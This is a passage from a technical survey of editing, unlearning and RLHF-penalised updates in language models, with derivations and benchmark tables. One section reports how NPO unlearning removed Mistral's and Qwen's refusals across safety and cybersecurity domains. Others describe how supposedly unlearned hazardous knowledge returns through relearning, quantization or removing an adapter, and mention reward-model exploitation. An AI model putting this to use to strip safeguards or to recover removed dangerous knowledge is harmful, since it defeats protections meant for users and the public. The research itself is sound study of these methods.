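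The remaining problem is to change W so that k\* produces v\* while other keys produce nearly the same values as before. Let the columns of K be the stored keys and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining left W as the least-squares fit between them, which means that (WK − V)Kᵀ = 0. For an update Δ, the new squared error is

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² = ‖WK − V‖² + 2⟨ΔK, WK − V⟩ + ‖ΔK‖².

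The middle term equals 2⟨Δ, (WK − V)Kᵀ⟩, which is zero. The first term doesn't depend on Δ. This leaves ‖ΔK‖², the total squared change in the outputs for stored keys, which is the *disturbance*. With C = KKᵀ, it can also be written as tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Writing r = v\* − Wk\* for the required change in output, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Minimize ½ tr(ΔCΔᵀ) subject to Δk\* = r.
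2. Introduce a vector of multipliers λ for the condition and set the derivative to zero. This gives ΔC = λk\*ᵀ, so Δ = λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.
3. Substitute this into Δk\* = r, which gives λ = r / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The update is therefore

Δ = r(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The edit's weight change has rank one because it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. This form follows from adding one new key-value pair while changing the outputs for stored keys as little as possible, so the rank doesn't have to be imposed separately. The matrix C captures which input directions the stored keys use heavily, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Replacing C with the identity matrix gives the smallest weight change that adds the new pair, which also has rank one.

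A layer with two inputs and one output shows the difference. Let C = diag(4, 1), so the stored keys use the first input more heavily than the second. Let k\* = (1, 1) and the required change be 1. Any update (a, b) with a + b = 1 writes the fact, and its disturbance is 4a² + b².

The smallest weight change that writes the fact is (0.5, 0.5), with a disturbance of 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25. For ROME, C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 1.25, so the update is (0.2, 0.8), with a disturbance of 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8. ROME's update is about 17% longer than the smallest one but disturbs the stored keys 36% less. Both updates have rank one and write the fact exactly, so neither rank nor size explains why ROME's causes less disturbance.

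#### What happened with single edits

Meng and colleagues tested each edit separately on CounterFact, always starting again from the original model. They compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer and with the same training under a cap on each weight's change:

| Model and editor | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
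| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, capped fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, capped fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

On GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the cap protected neighbours as well as ROME did, but the capped model preferred the new answer on fewer than half of the paraphrases. Meng and colleagues also used capped fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then responded to one prompt by writing about Curie developing vaccines and to another by writing about him discovering radium.

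The cap may therefore have protected the neighbours partly because the capped update hardly changed the fact beyond the exact wording of the request. Two methods can do equally well on the edited prompt without having learned the same thing. ROME did well on both measures, but its formula may not be the only reason, because its search for v\* also used many random prefixes and a KL term, which the fine-tuning baselines lacked.

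### Writing many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated use soon damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that its performance on GPT-J began to degrade at 32 edits. Their replacement, MEMIT, solves for a whole batch of facts together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and R holds the required changes in output, the update to one layer is

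Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, multiplied by a constant that sets the weight of preserving old facts relative to writing new ones. MEMIT does not have to write each fact exactly. In the two-input example with C₀ = diag(4, 1), the update would be (0.11, 0.44), which points in the same direction as ROME's but makes only 56% of the required change. The disturbance falls to 0.25.

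MEMIT also spreads the required change over several layers, six in GPT-J. The first layer makes a sixth of the change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes the rest. Meng and colleagues did this because earlier work suggested that smaller weight changes are more robust.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had 98.9% edit success and fine-tuning with weight decay had 99.4%. But the fine-tuned model's neighbourhood score was 46.9%, compared with 73.7% for MEMIT and 83.5% for the unedited model. The fine-tuned model also could no longer write normal text, even though Meng and colleagues had tuned the weight decay for this number of edits. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, as a broken model would.

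#### Projecting onto unused directions

MEMIT charges for disturbing old keys but doesn't forbid it. AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), tries to forbid it. The method takes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and collects their keys in a matrix K₀. It then finds the input directions that these keys don't use, known as the *null space*, and builds a matrix P that removes every other direction. Since PK₀ = 0, any update of the form ΔP leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged:

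(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

No direction is perfectly unused in practice, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01. They then minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

where V₁ holds the new values and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The projection protects the Wikipedia facts, while earlier edits get only a penalty.

In the two-input example, projecting out the first direction would give the update (0, 1). The disturbance would be zero if the stored keys never used the second direction, but with C = diag(4, 1) it is 1, which is worse than ROME's 0.8. A hard projection therefore depends on correctly judging that the stored keys don't use the remaining directions. This update is also the longest of those considered here that write the full change, so null-space editing can require a larger weight change than the alternatives.

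Edits along used directions can also be safe, because a change to a layer's output does no harm if it has no effect on later layers. *CrispEdit* (2026) therefore restricts edits to directions in which the loss on existing capabilities has low curvature. ROME's C is also a curvature matrix, but for the squared error of a single layer's outputs. *CrispEdit* uses Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes KL divergence, to make the calculation practical for models with billions of parameters. *KLOD* (2026) goes back to constraining outputs and aims to preserve the non-target distribution.

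### Thousands of edits in a row

A model in use would need corrections over months or years, so the harder test is sequential. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each model in twenty batches of 100:

| Editor | Llama 3 8B: edit success | Paraphrase success | Neighbourhood score | GPT-J: edit success | Paraphrase success | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
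| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% | 92.2% | 72.4% | 43.4% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| PRUNE | 68.3% | 64.8% | 49.8% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 53.9% |
| RECT | 66.1% | 63.6% | 61.4% | 98.8% | 86.6% | 72.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

PRUNE limits the edited matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. RECT keeps only the weight changes that are large relative to the original weights.

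On Llama 3, the other methods had mostly broken down, so AlphaEdit's lead there shows that it kept working more than it shows fewer side effects at equal success. GPT-J offers a better comparison because MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored within about a point of each other on both edit success and paraphrases. AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score was still twelve points higher, which is the best evidence from sequential editing that the choice of constraint affects side effects at equal success.

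Fang and colleagues also tested the projection more directly by adding it to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT. On average, it improved their editing scores by 28% and their general ability by 43%. On six general language tests, Llama 3 kept its original scores through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while its scores with the older methods were approaching zero by 2,000 edits.

However, the proof that preserved facts don't change covers only the sampled keys and the directions they span. Llama 3's neighbourhood score still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. A CounterFact neighbour may have a key that resembles the edited subject's in a direction the sample hardly used.

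#### Why models collapse

One possible cause is the growing size of the total update. ROME's formula does not penalize the change that earlier edits have already made to the matrix. The sum of 2,000 equally large edits would have about 45 times the norm of a single edit if their directions were unrelated, and 2,000 times the norm if they all pointed the same way. The matrix C also describes keys from the original model, and the model's keys can shift as edits to earlier layers accumulate.

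The scores above measure behaviour, not the norm of the total update, so they can't separate these causes. But they suggest that better conditioning alone isn't enough. PRUNE's edit success was barely higher than MEMIT's on Llama 3 and much lower on GPT-J, at least in Fang and colleagues' tests.

Null-space projection delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) matched the original paper's edit, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, edit success was between 48% and 49% on all four models tested, and the other two scores were close to 50%.

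After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B had lost much of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at telling which requests to refuse, even though none of the edited facts were about refusals.

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have filled the available null space. A matrix with n inputs can store at most n arbitrary key-value pairs exactly if the keys are independent, and confining edits to a null space lowers that limit. But GPT-J's edit success returned to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if the space had filled up. Its scores on the general tests had also declined only gradually. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery was real or came from the evaluation,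 and the shared drop at 5,000 edits may have come from the evaluation too.

Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% edit success and a neighbourhood score that fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because those models arrange or normalize their layers differently. Even the original models wrote incoherent text after editing, although they scored almost perfectly on the edits. The researchers couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

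### Is ordinary fine-tuning really a poor editor?

Fine-tuning ranks last or nearly last among the methods compared in many model-editing papers. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, attribute this to how those papers apply it. The usual code trains on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves to the next and never goes back, whereas normal fine-tuning passes through the whole dataset several times.

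Yang and colleagues changed only this ordering, still training on one fact per step. On 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the success rate for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B rose from 75.3% to 99.7%. Under the old ordering, later edits had overwritten earlier ones, so the model ended with 96% of the last 200 facts but only 51% of the first 200.

General ability still suffered, and low rank seemed to help only where fewer edits were learned. With the new ordering, a LoRA variant called AdaLoRA kept 11 to 26 points more general ability than fine-tuning on the three models tested, though the share of edits it learned was 9 to 12 points lower. Another variant, RoseLoRA, kept the most general ability, but that result is meaningless because it learned at most 4% of the edits.

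Yang and colleagues then increased the number of facts in each training step, which averages out some of the gradient noise. With this change, the model's general ability was higher after fine-tuning than after AdaLoRA. Much of the protection that low rank appeared to give had therefore come from comparing it with an unnecessarily noisy form of fine-tuning. Larger batches slightly reduced success on paraphrased prompts, more so for AdaLoRA.

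Instead of full fine-tuning, they recommend restricting which weights the update can change, without limiting its rank or norm. They tried 160 locations in Llama 3 8B and found that nearly any of them could store the edits. Changing a single feed-forward matrix, usually in a later layer, preserved more general ability than changing a whole layer. Training all the weights or several layers did so badly that they dropped those options.

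The resulting method beat the best rival editors by an average of 34% in edit success and handled 100,000 edits while preserving general ability. AlphaEdit broke down well before that point, but the two methods don't solve quite the same problem. The fine-tuning method stores every past edit and trains on all of them again, whereas AlphaEdit can add a batch without revisiting earlier ones. This difference may not matter to people who can store a list of corrections, as most can. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already found that lightly modified fine-tuning could match or beat specialized editors when changing many facts at once.

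Part of the specialized editors' reputation also comes from generous tests. In the usual test, the program supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while checking each new one, so a single mistake can't derail the rest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), from much of the same group as Yang and colleagues' paper, compares this with letting the model write its own answer. For single edits to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of correct answers fell sharply:

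| Editor | zsRE: usual test | zsRE: realistic test | QAEdit: usual test | QAEdit: realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.2% | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| MEND | 96.7% | 28.8% | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| ROME | 96.4% | 74.1% | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 95.0% | 68.5% | 92.9% | 55.2% |

ROME beats fine-tuning by 18 points on zsRE when the model has to write its own answers, although the two methods score similarly on the usual zsRE test. On QAEdit, another question-answering dataset, fine-tuning is slightly ahead. Editing studies that compare the side effects of methods matched at 95% to 100% success may therefore be comparing a fact the model can use with one it can only recognize.

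## Does the form of the update matter when the aim is to remove knowledge?

Model editing replaces one answer with another, while *unlearning* tries to remove an answer, usually because the training data contained private, copyrighted or dangerous material. The trainer starts with a *forget set* of examples whose influence should disappear and a *retain set* of examples on which the model should perform as before. A *utility score* measures how well the model still answers questions outside the forget set.

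*TOFU* (2024), a widely used benchmark, tests unlearning on invented facts. A model learns 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because nobody else has written about these authors, researchers can train a second copy on only the remaining ones to get a model that never learned the forgotten material. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test comparing how the two models rate right and wrong answers to the forgotten questions. The unlearning counts as a success if the p-value is above 0.05, meaning the test finds no significant difference between the models.

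Forget quality is awkward to match. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a run in which it was close to zero after the first epoch, 0.29 after the second and close to zero again after the third. It rose briefly because the probability of the right answers passed through the correct level on its way down, but by then the model was already replying in gibberish. The paper mostly uses *forget efficacy* instead, which is 1 minus the average of five scores that are high when the model still knows the answer. (Its lead author, Xiaojian Yuan, is not the Yuan of HRA.)

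### A loss with no stopping point

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, and this loss can't go below zero. The simplest unlearning method, *gradient ascent*, raises the same loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the formula doesn't define when the model has forgotten enough.

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) shows that the push on the right token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This factor shrinks during ordinary training, from 0.9 at p = 0.1 to 0.01 at p = 0.99, but grows during gradient ascent, reaching 0.999 at p = 0.001.

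Once forgetting levels off, more training mostly adds damage. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), forgetting in Qwen3.5-27B improved mainly in the first two or three epochs. Over five epochs of gradient ascent, the score for nearby knowledge fell from about 0.92 to 0.74. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent with no protection on Llama-2-7B, and utility fell to zero on both datasets.

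### What each objective protects

*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set:

total loss = average of log p(y|x) over the forget set − λ · average of log p(y|x) over the retain set.

The retain term of the loss can't fall below zero, but the forget term can fall without limit, so the forget term may still dominate. When Yuan and colleagues used this loss with full fine-tuning to remove knowledge of 5% of the TOFU authors, the model's utility dropped to zero.

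TOFU also includes a version that replaces the retain part with a KL penalty on the retain prompts. (Yuan and colleagues put the model being trained first in the divergence, while Abitante and colleagues put the original model first.) The penalty doesn't limit the forget loss either. In the same experiments, gradient ascent with the KL penalty ended with zero utility at 5% and 10%.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) changes the forget loss itself:

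loss = −(2/β) · average over the forget set of ln σ(−β ln(p/p_ref)),

where p is now the probability of the whole answer, p_ref is its probability under the original model, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This loss can't go below zero. Writing u for p/p_ref, its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2uᵝ/(1 + uᵝ). The multiplier starts at 1. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it falls to 0.02 once a 20-token answer has become ten times less likely at every token. NPO therefore slows down by itself, and Yuan and colleagues found that doubling the training to ten epochs brought no further forgetting.

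Yuan and colleagues propose training the model to assign equal probability to all tokens on the forget set, which also gives the loss a lower bound. Combined with ordinary training on the retain set, this kept utility at 73 to 75 out of 100 with forget efficacy of 92 to 95. However, the model answers the forgotten questions with nonsense.

*Representation misdirection* (RMU) comes from the team that built WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. It works on the model's internal activations, h, at one chosen layer:

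loss = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h_ref(x_retain)‖².

The vector u is a fixed random direction, and c is a fixed length. The first term scrambles the activations for forget text, and the second keeps those for retain text near the original. Training changes weights only in that layer and the two before it, so this method limits the location of the update instead of its rank or size. The first term reaches zero when the activations match their fixed target.

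Other methods constrain the update directly. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a null-space projection, as AlphaEdit does for facts. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) uses a sine function to bound the adapter, which compensates for the unbounded loss. It reports the lowest memorization scores of the methods tested on three GPT-Neo models, with competitive general ability.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

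No direct comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning was designed to match forget quality across a range of settings. Cha and colleagues came closest by training until unlearning succeeded before measuring general ability. They used gradient difference to remove 32 memorized passages at a time from GPT-Neo-125M. With LoRA, the model hadn't forgotten enough after 20 epochs. More epochs or a higher learning rate made it forget enough, but it then lost much more of its reasoning and dialogue ability than with full fine-tuning.

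This is evidence against LoRA at roughly equal forgetting, but it comes from a very small model and depended on the loss and the starting point. Cha and colleagues replaced gradient ascent with a bounded loss that lowers the probability of the correct token and raises that of its closest competitor. They also initialized the LoRA factors with the weights most important to the forget set, much as PiSSA initializes them with the strongest components of the weights. With both changes, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning.

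Yuan and colleagues ran nine objectives on TOFU at three forget-set sizes, using Llama-2-7B with full fine-tuning and with rank-8 LoRA. They didn't match forgetting, but in eight of the 27 comparisons the two methods ended within about two points of each other on forget efficacy:

| Objective and share of authors | Full: forget efficacy | Full: utility | LoRA: forget efficacy | LoRA: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
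| Gradient difference, 1% | 59.1 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent with KL, 1% | 60.3 | 64.8 | 61.4 | 50.5 |
| NPO with retain training, 5% | 69.2 | 54.7 | 70.3 | 51.9 |
| Equal probabilities, 5% | 93.1 | 74.7 | 93.0 | 74.4 |
| "I don't know" with answer preservation, 5% | 74.8 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Gradient difference, 10% | 93.5 | 55.9 | 91.3 | 57.5 |
| NPO with retain training, 10% | 76.7 | 56.5 | 77.5 | 53.5 |
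| "I don't know" with answer preservation, 10% | 74.3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 76.0 |

LoRA has lower utility in six of the eight, by 14 to 17 points in the first two rows, and leads by less than two points in the other two. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LoRA generally preserves utility better. That conclusion comes largely from runs in which full fine-tuning collapsed and LoRA forgot far less. When they trained the model to say "I don't know" about 5% of the authors, without answer preservation, full fine-tuning had zero utility and a forget efficacy of 79.5, while LoRA had a utility of 74.9 and a forget efficacy of only 26.3. One collapse does favour LoRA. With the same objective at 10%, LoRA's utility was 42.9 against 5.8 for full fine-tuning, and its forget efficacy was five points lower.

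The tuning also favoured LoRA. Yuan and colleagues tried four learning rates for LoRA and reported the result that best balanced utility and forgetting, but they used only one rate for full fine-tuning. A lower rate might have prevented some of the collapses.

#### The order of the steps

Another experiment on the same benchmark suggests that LoRA sometimes compensates for a poor training schedule. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, averaged results over five forget sets. When the forget set was 1% of the data and every step combined the forget loss (equal probabilities) with the retain loss, full fine-tuning and LoRA reached almost the same forget efficacy (95.9 and 96.1), but LoRA had higher utility (73.9, compared with 59.7 for full fine-tuning).

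They then alternated one forget step with five retain steps. Full fine-tuning reached a forget efficacy of 97.3 and a utility of 74.9, compared with 95.8 and 76.0 for LoRA, so LoRA's lead in utility shrank from 14 points to about one. If both schedules ran for the stated 300 steps, alternating also cut the number of forget steps from 300 to 50, so the first fully fine-tuned model may have been trained on too many forget steps.

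With 10% of the data to forget and alternating steps, full fine-tuning had higher forget efficacy than LoRA (96.9 against 88.8) and slightly higher utility. Zhong and colleagues attribute LoRA's lower scores to the limited capacity of a rank-8 update. But they give only one learning rate for these experiments, 0.00001, which would be very low for LoRA, so slow training could explain the scores equally well.

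#### Other data, other rankings

Abitante and colleagues found that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning in some settings and worse in others on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget either the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. With gradient difference on the novels, both methods stopped the model from reciting the text and left similar scores for knowledge of the plot (36.3 for full fine-tuning and 37.7 for LoRA), but utility was 68.7 with full fine-tuning and 61.9 with LoRA. With the KL penalty instead, utility was 62 for both methods, but LoRA reduced the plot score to zero while full fine-tuning left it at 34.6. On the news articles, NPO with retain training again gave both methods equal utility, but LoRA forgot less.

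The largest recent comparison is *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), in which Chunlin Liu (not the Liu of the optimizer study), Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads text and images, to forget facts about 250 real people, places and works. They selected a learning rate for each objective but did not equalize how much the model forgot under full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts by 3.8 to 13.2 points more than rank-32 LoRA did, and on related facts by 5.3 to 9.1 points more.

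With NPO on images, for instance, LoRA lowered target accuracy by 24 points and accuracy on related facts by 7, while full fine-tuning lowered them by 37 and 15. LoRA's ratio looks better, but the last points of forgetting may do the most damage to related facts, and LoRA forgot less overall. The choice of objective could also matter more than the choice of parameterization. Full fine-tuning with an objective that favors false answers over true ones kept about 71% accuracy on related facts, the same as LoRA with gradient ascent, but forgot nine points more.

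*LUNE* (2025) reports that its LoRA method outperforms full fine-tuning on both forgetting and utility. But it also chooses the matrices, rank and stopping time to suit LoRA, so the improvement can't be attributed to low rank alone.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) combines the main benchmarks, methods, metrics and stress tests in one software package, which should make a matched comparison much easier to run. Even then, equal scores might not mean equal forgetting. In *Position* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks and found that supposedly forgotten information was still accessible, or that retained knowledge was damaged much more than the original tests had shown.

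### Small updates and incomplete removal

In most fine-tuning, a smaller update that reaches the target is better, but in unlearning it can mean that the knowledge is still there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) notes that erasure often leaves the weights close to their old values, so a small later change, even from training on unrelated material, may undo the erasure.

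*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) gives good evidence that an unlearned model's weights can retain information that isn't apparent from its outputs. Models unlearned by standard methods quickly relearned the removed ability. A freshly initialized network trained to imitate the unlearned model showed the same forgetting but relearned substantially more slowly. The KL divergence between the two models' outputs could therefore be small even though the unlearning is much easier to reverse in one of them.

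Rounding a model's weights exposes the same weakness. To save memory, people often store weights at lower precision, which rounds each one to the nearest of a limited set of values. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the spacing between those values, the old and new weights may round to the same number. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this can bring back much of the forgotten content. The paper attributes this to the small learning rates and retain-set penalties used to protect utility. A tight cap on how far each weight may move would carry the same risk, even if it preserved other behaviour well.

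Abitante and colleagues propose LoRA as a remedy because it tolerates higher learning rates, which produce larger updates. The LoRA models' scores generally changed less after rounding. But in the fully fine-tuned models, rounding mostly lowered both memorization and utility, so it restored little knowledge that LoRA could have kept from returning.

*BLADE* (2026) argues that LoRA's low rank prevents catastrophic drift in the weights, but low rank doesn't limit the size of an update. A more certain benefit, which the paper also mentions, is that switching off the adapter restores the original model. This lets a developer reverse a mistake, but it also lets anyone who receives the adapter and base model as separate files recover the removed knowledge.

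Even a large update doesn't guarantee removal. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that resistance to relearning depends on which weights move, not only on how far they move. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most of the change during unlearning occurs in the strongest directions of variation in a model's activations, and that these directions also recover the most during relearning. This held under full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 8 to 64, so the parameterization made no visible difference to this pattern.

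*Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) reports that unlearning methods that are harder to reverse often substantially reduce general ability. A fair test of LoRA against full fine-tuning would therefore compare the utility of models that have forgotten the same amount and relearn it equally easily. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) offers a possible shortcut, a measure of how accessible the forgotten knowledge remains. One version of this measure had a correlation of 0.71 with later recovery among models unlearned by the same method.

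### Removing refusals in one domain

Trainers can also use unlearning to remove a behavior. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025; ACL 2026), Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues removed a model's refusals in one domain and checked whether it still refused in six others. They collected requests that Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B refused, then used NPO with those refusals as the answers to forget. Unlike in the usual experiments on emergent misalignment, the training included no harmful answers.

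Removing cybersecurity refusals had fairly narrow effects. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% on cybersecurity and from 94% to 64% on general safety, but hardly changed on bias. Qwen's fell from 93% to 10% on cybersecurity and only from 98% to 91% on safety.

Removing safety refusals spread much further. The table gives refusal rates before unlearning, after it, and after a version that included retain data:

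| Domain | Mistral: before | Mistral: after | Mistral: with retain data | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | Qwen: with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% | 98.0% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% | 93.0% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 100.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Toxicity | 100.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 71.0% | 83.0% |
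| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 7.0% | 12.3% |

On both models, cybersecurity refusals ended up rarer than refusals in the domain that Mushtaq and colleagues had targeted. This was not apparent from the models' general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Scores fell by only 1.1 points for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen, partly because the experimenters stopped training before the score could drop by 3%.

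The retain data consisted of refusals from the other domains and some ordinary instructions, which the model learned by SFT alongside the unlearning. This restored cybersecurity refusals completely on Mistral and about halfway on Qwen, but bias refusals recovered much less. Retain data worked better when the main training was SFT on harmful answers instead of NPO. In that setup, adding it on Mistral brought bias refusals back up from 45% to 96%, while safety refusals stayed at 28%.

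Calling these results emergent misalignment stretches the term, because the experiment measured refusals, not harmful behaviour that nobody requested, and because "safety" is a broad category that may overlap with the other six. Mushtaq and colleagues found such an overlap in Mistral before any unlearning. The model's activations for safety requests resembled those for every other domain, while its activations for cybersecurity requests mainly resembled those for safety. This pattern matches how far the effects of each intervention spread.

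We can't tell from Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment which parameterization causes fewer side effects. They trained Mistral using LoRA at ranks between 128 and 512, and the side effect still reached most of the other domains. LoRA was too weak to remove safety refusals from Qwen, which refused in the form of computer code instead of complying. They switched to full fine-tuning for that case, so there is no successful LoRA run to compare it with.

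## Do KL penalties and trust regions protect other behaviour in RLHF?

In unlearning, a KL penalty often failed to stop a loss with no lower limit from ruining the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same kind of penalty while the model pursues a learned reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three stages:

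1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 by SFT on example answers from a team of about 40 contractors.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learned to predict their choices. The difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers the first.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to customers' prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

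In the third stage, they subtracted β ln(π/π_SFT) from the reward, where π_SFT is the model after the first stage. Averaged over the model's own answers, this term is a KL penalty. Its stated aim was to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, not to protect unrelated abilities.

### A limit on each step and a price on the total

A trust region does something different. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) improves the expected reward subject to

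average over prompts of KL(π_old(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)) ≤ δ,

where π_old is the model that wrote the latest batch of answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, replaces this constraint with clipping. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, give the objective as

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), with ρ = π/π_old.

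A is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better a choice turned out than expected, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2, a common value, and a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 10%. The objective stops growing once the token reaches 12%, so there is nothing to gain from pushing it further. (It can still go further, because training on other tokens changes the same weights.)

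The updated model then becomes π_old, and the next limit starts from 12%. Ten rounds like this could raise the token's probability from 10% to 62%. A KL penalty always measures change from the same reference model, so in the tenth round it penalizes the accumulated change from all ten.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran PPO with clipping but no KL penalty. Clipping slowed the drift from the initial model but did not stop it, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Steps in a steady direction would produce this growth, because the KL divergence from a small change in a distribution is proportional to the square of the change's size.

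Some evidence suggests that a trust region alone can protect other abilities. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies a trust region to SFT and reports smaller drops in performance than plain SFT on maths and general-knowledge tests outside the training domain. However, plain SFT at a lower learning rate might do just as well.

### The best possible penalised model

The KL penalty has an exact solution if the model can take any distribution over answers. For one prompt, training maximizes

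J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, identify the best π as an updated version of the reference model, with the reward as the new evidence. The derivation has three steps:

1. Define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers.
2. Rearrange this to get r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.
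3. Substitute it into J. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence has its minimum, zero, only when its two distributions are equal, so the best model is π*.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, B's weight is 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and A's is 0.8, so the best model gives B 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives B 99.98% of the time.

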